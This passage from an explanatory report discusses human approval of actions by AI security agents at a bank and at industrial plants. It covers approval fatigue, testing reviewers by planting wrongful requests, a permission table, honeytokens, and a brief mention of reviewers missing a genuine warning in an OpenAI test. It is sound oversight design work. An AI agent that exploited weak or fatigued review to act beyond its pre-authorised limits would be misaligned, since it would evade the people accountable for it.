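Approval fatigue has a different cause. A person who gets too many requests stops reading them carefully, even if they don't trust the machine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tenth of all requests are wrong. With ten requests a day, a fresh analyst catches 90% of the bad ones and lets through one every ten days. With a hundred a day, the analyst tires, catches only half and lets through five a day, so ten times as many requests lead to fifty times as many mistakes. Requiring approval for harmless actions can therefore make dangerous ones less safe. If the bank pre-authorises laptop isolation, the analyst has more attention left for requests that affect the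 payment server.

More accurate machines don't solve this problem, and may make it harder to notice. If 99% of requests are right, someone who approves everything without reading it is also right 99% of the time. A high approval rate is therefore no evidence of the quality of the review, since perfect and careless reviewers would both have one.

The bank could measure *e* by occasionally planting wrongful requests, with software to block them from being carried out. If reviewers approve 10 of 40, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 13% to 41%. Even with that rough estimate, the bank could judge whether its approval gate has any effect. For the payment server in the example, an *e* of 41% would still be good enough.

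A reviewer who sees only the model's summary will probably accept any mistake in it. A request to isolate a payment server, for example, should therefore include the original log entries and list the services that would stop. Someone who knows the payment system should answer it, because a tier 1 analyst may not know enough to refuse.

Reviewers can also wrongly let activity continue after a genuine warning, as OpenAI's staff did in June during the ExploitGym test. Pausing by default, as OpenAI now does for severe alerts, reduces that risk.

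### Industrial control and other safety-critical systems

Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security, supports faster automated defence but warns that the wrong defensive action can disrupt industrial and medical systems as much as the attack. Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines.

An action often stays reversible for less time than it would seem from the network alone. In a bank's data centre, for example, controllers run the cooling. If a security agent sees strange traffic and isolates a controller, the cooling may continue on its last settings or stop, and staff may lose their temperature readings. Reconnecting the controller takes a minute but doesn't repair servers that have overheated. In a chemical plant or a hospital, the equivalent mistake could injure somebody.

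Factories let machines act without approval when safety requires it. If the pressure in a vessel gets too high, a safety system can shut the process down before anyone could react. Engineers choose a physical measurement as the trigger and design the shutdown to leave the plant in a safe state. An AI that detects a possible intruder, however, has much weaker evidence and may be unable to predict what state its response will leave the plant in.

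An engineer who understands the process should therefore approve any action that affects a controller. For a faster response, the plant could still let the SOC automatically cut the connection to the office network, if engineers have first tested that the plant runs safely without it. The controllers would keep running, and an attacker in the office network would lose the route to them.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on energy and smart grids, recommends limits based on human judgement, explicit thresholds at which a person must intervene, and a record that others can audit. It also warns of consequences across borders. An automatic response that disconnects part of a power grid, unlike one that isolates a laptop at a bank, might affect a neighbouring country, whose government might mistake it for an attack.

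### Permission in advance

Krell recommends that organisations approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Each system should have a clear owner, ordinary software should check the action, and someone should have tested how to reverse it. Actions with broad or uncertain effects would still need approval. This is close to Chismon's position and would remove much of the delay that worries his critics.

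*Agentic AI and Security* (2026) has a shorter rule, which would pre-authorise containment but not remediation. This makes sense because isolating a laptop leaves the evidence in place, while rebuilding it may destroy the evidence. The rule isn't enough by itself, though. Isolating the payment server is also containment, but it could stop payments. Installing a well-tested patch on a spare machine is remediation, but does little harm if it fails.

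Permission can also depend on conditions. The makers of self-driving cars state the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself, and outside those conditions it must hand over to a person or stop. A security tool could have similar limits. Its permission to isolate laptops might lapse if the inventory is out of date, because the tool could then mistake a server for a laptop. For the bank, the result might look like this:

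| Action | Permission | When it must ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and summarise alerts | Acts alone | When it needs private data outside its usual access |
| Isolate a staff laptop | Acts alone, up to an hourly cap | At the cap, or if the inventory is out of date |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Acts alone | If nobody is on duty to restore it |
| Block one outside address for the payment server | Acts alone for 30 minutes | To extend the block, or if the address belongs to a known supplier |
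| Isolate the payment server | Needs a named manager's approval | Always |
| Isolate a cooling controller | Needs a data-centre engineer's approval | Always |

The bank can also base automatic actions on stronger evidence. In November the NCSC recommended planting honeytokens, such as a fake password in a place where no legitimate user would look. An attempt to use that password is much more likely to be a real attack than an ordinary alert is. A honeytoken is therefore a good trigger for isolating a laptop without human approval, provided the bank's own scanners and AI agents are configured to leave it alone.

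Responsibility may be harder to assign for an automatic action than for one that somebody approved. McFarlane argues that liability should follow control, and that an organisation that gives an agent too much authority and too little supervision should answer for the result. Under the arrangement in the table, the manager who set the cap would be responsible for it, which seems fairer than blaming an analyst who had ten seconds to approve the hundredth request of the night.

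The evidence for these arrangements is thin. Researchers have tested some parts, such as Canale's fixed policy and Addington's rules, but only in simulations and small trials. Krell's classes and Chismon's five factors are proposals from experienced people, and neither comes with a trial showing that organisations using them suffer less harm than those where a person approves every step.

A bank could begin such a trial with its own records. Two people would separately rate last year's containment actions on the five factors, without seeing what happened afterwards. The bank would then compare their ratings with the disruption each action caused. If the raters often disagreed about which actions were low-risk, or if actions they both rated as low-risk had caused outages, the bank would know not to automate those actions yet.
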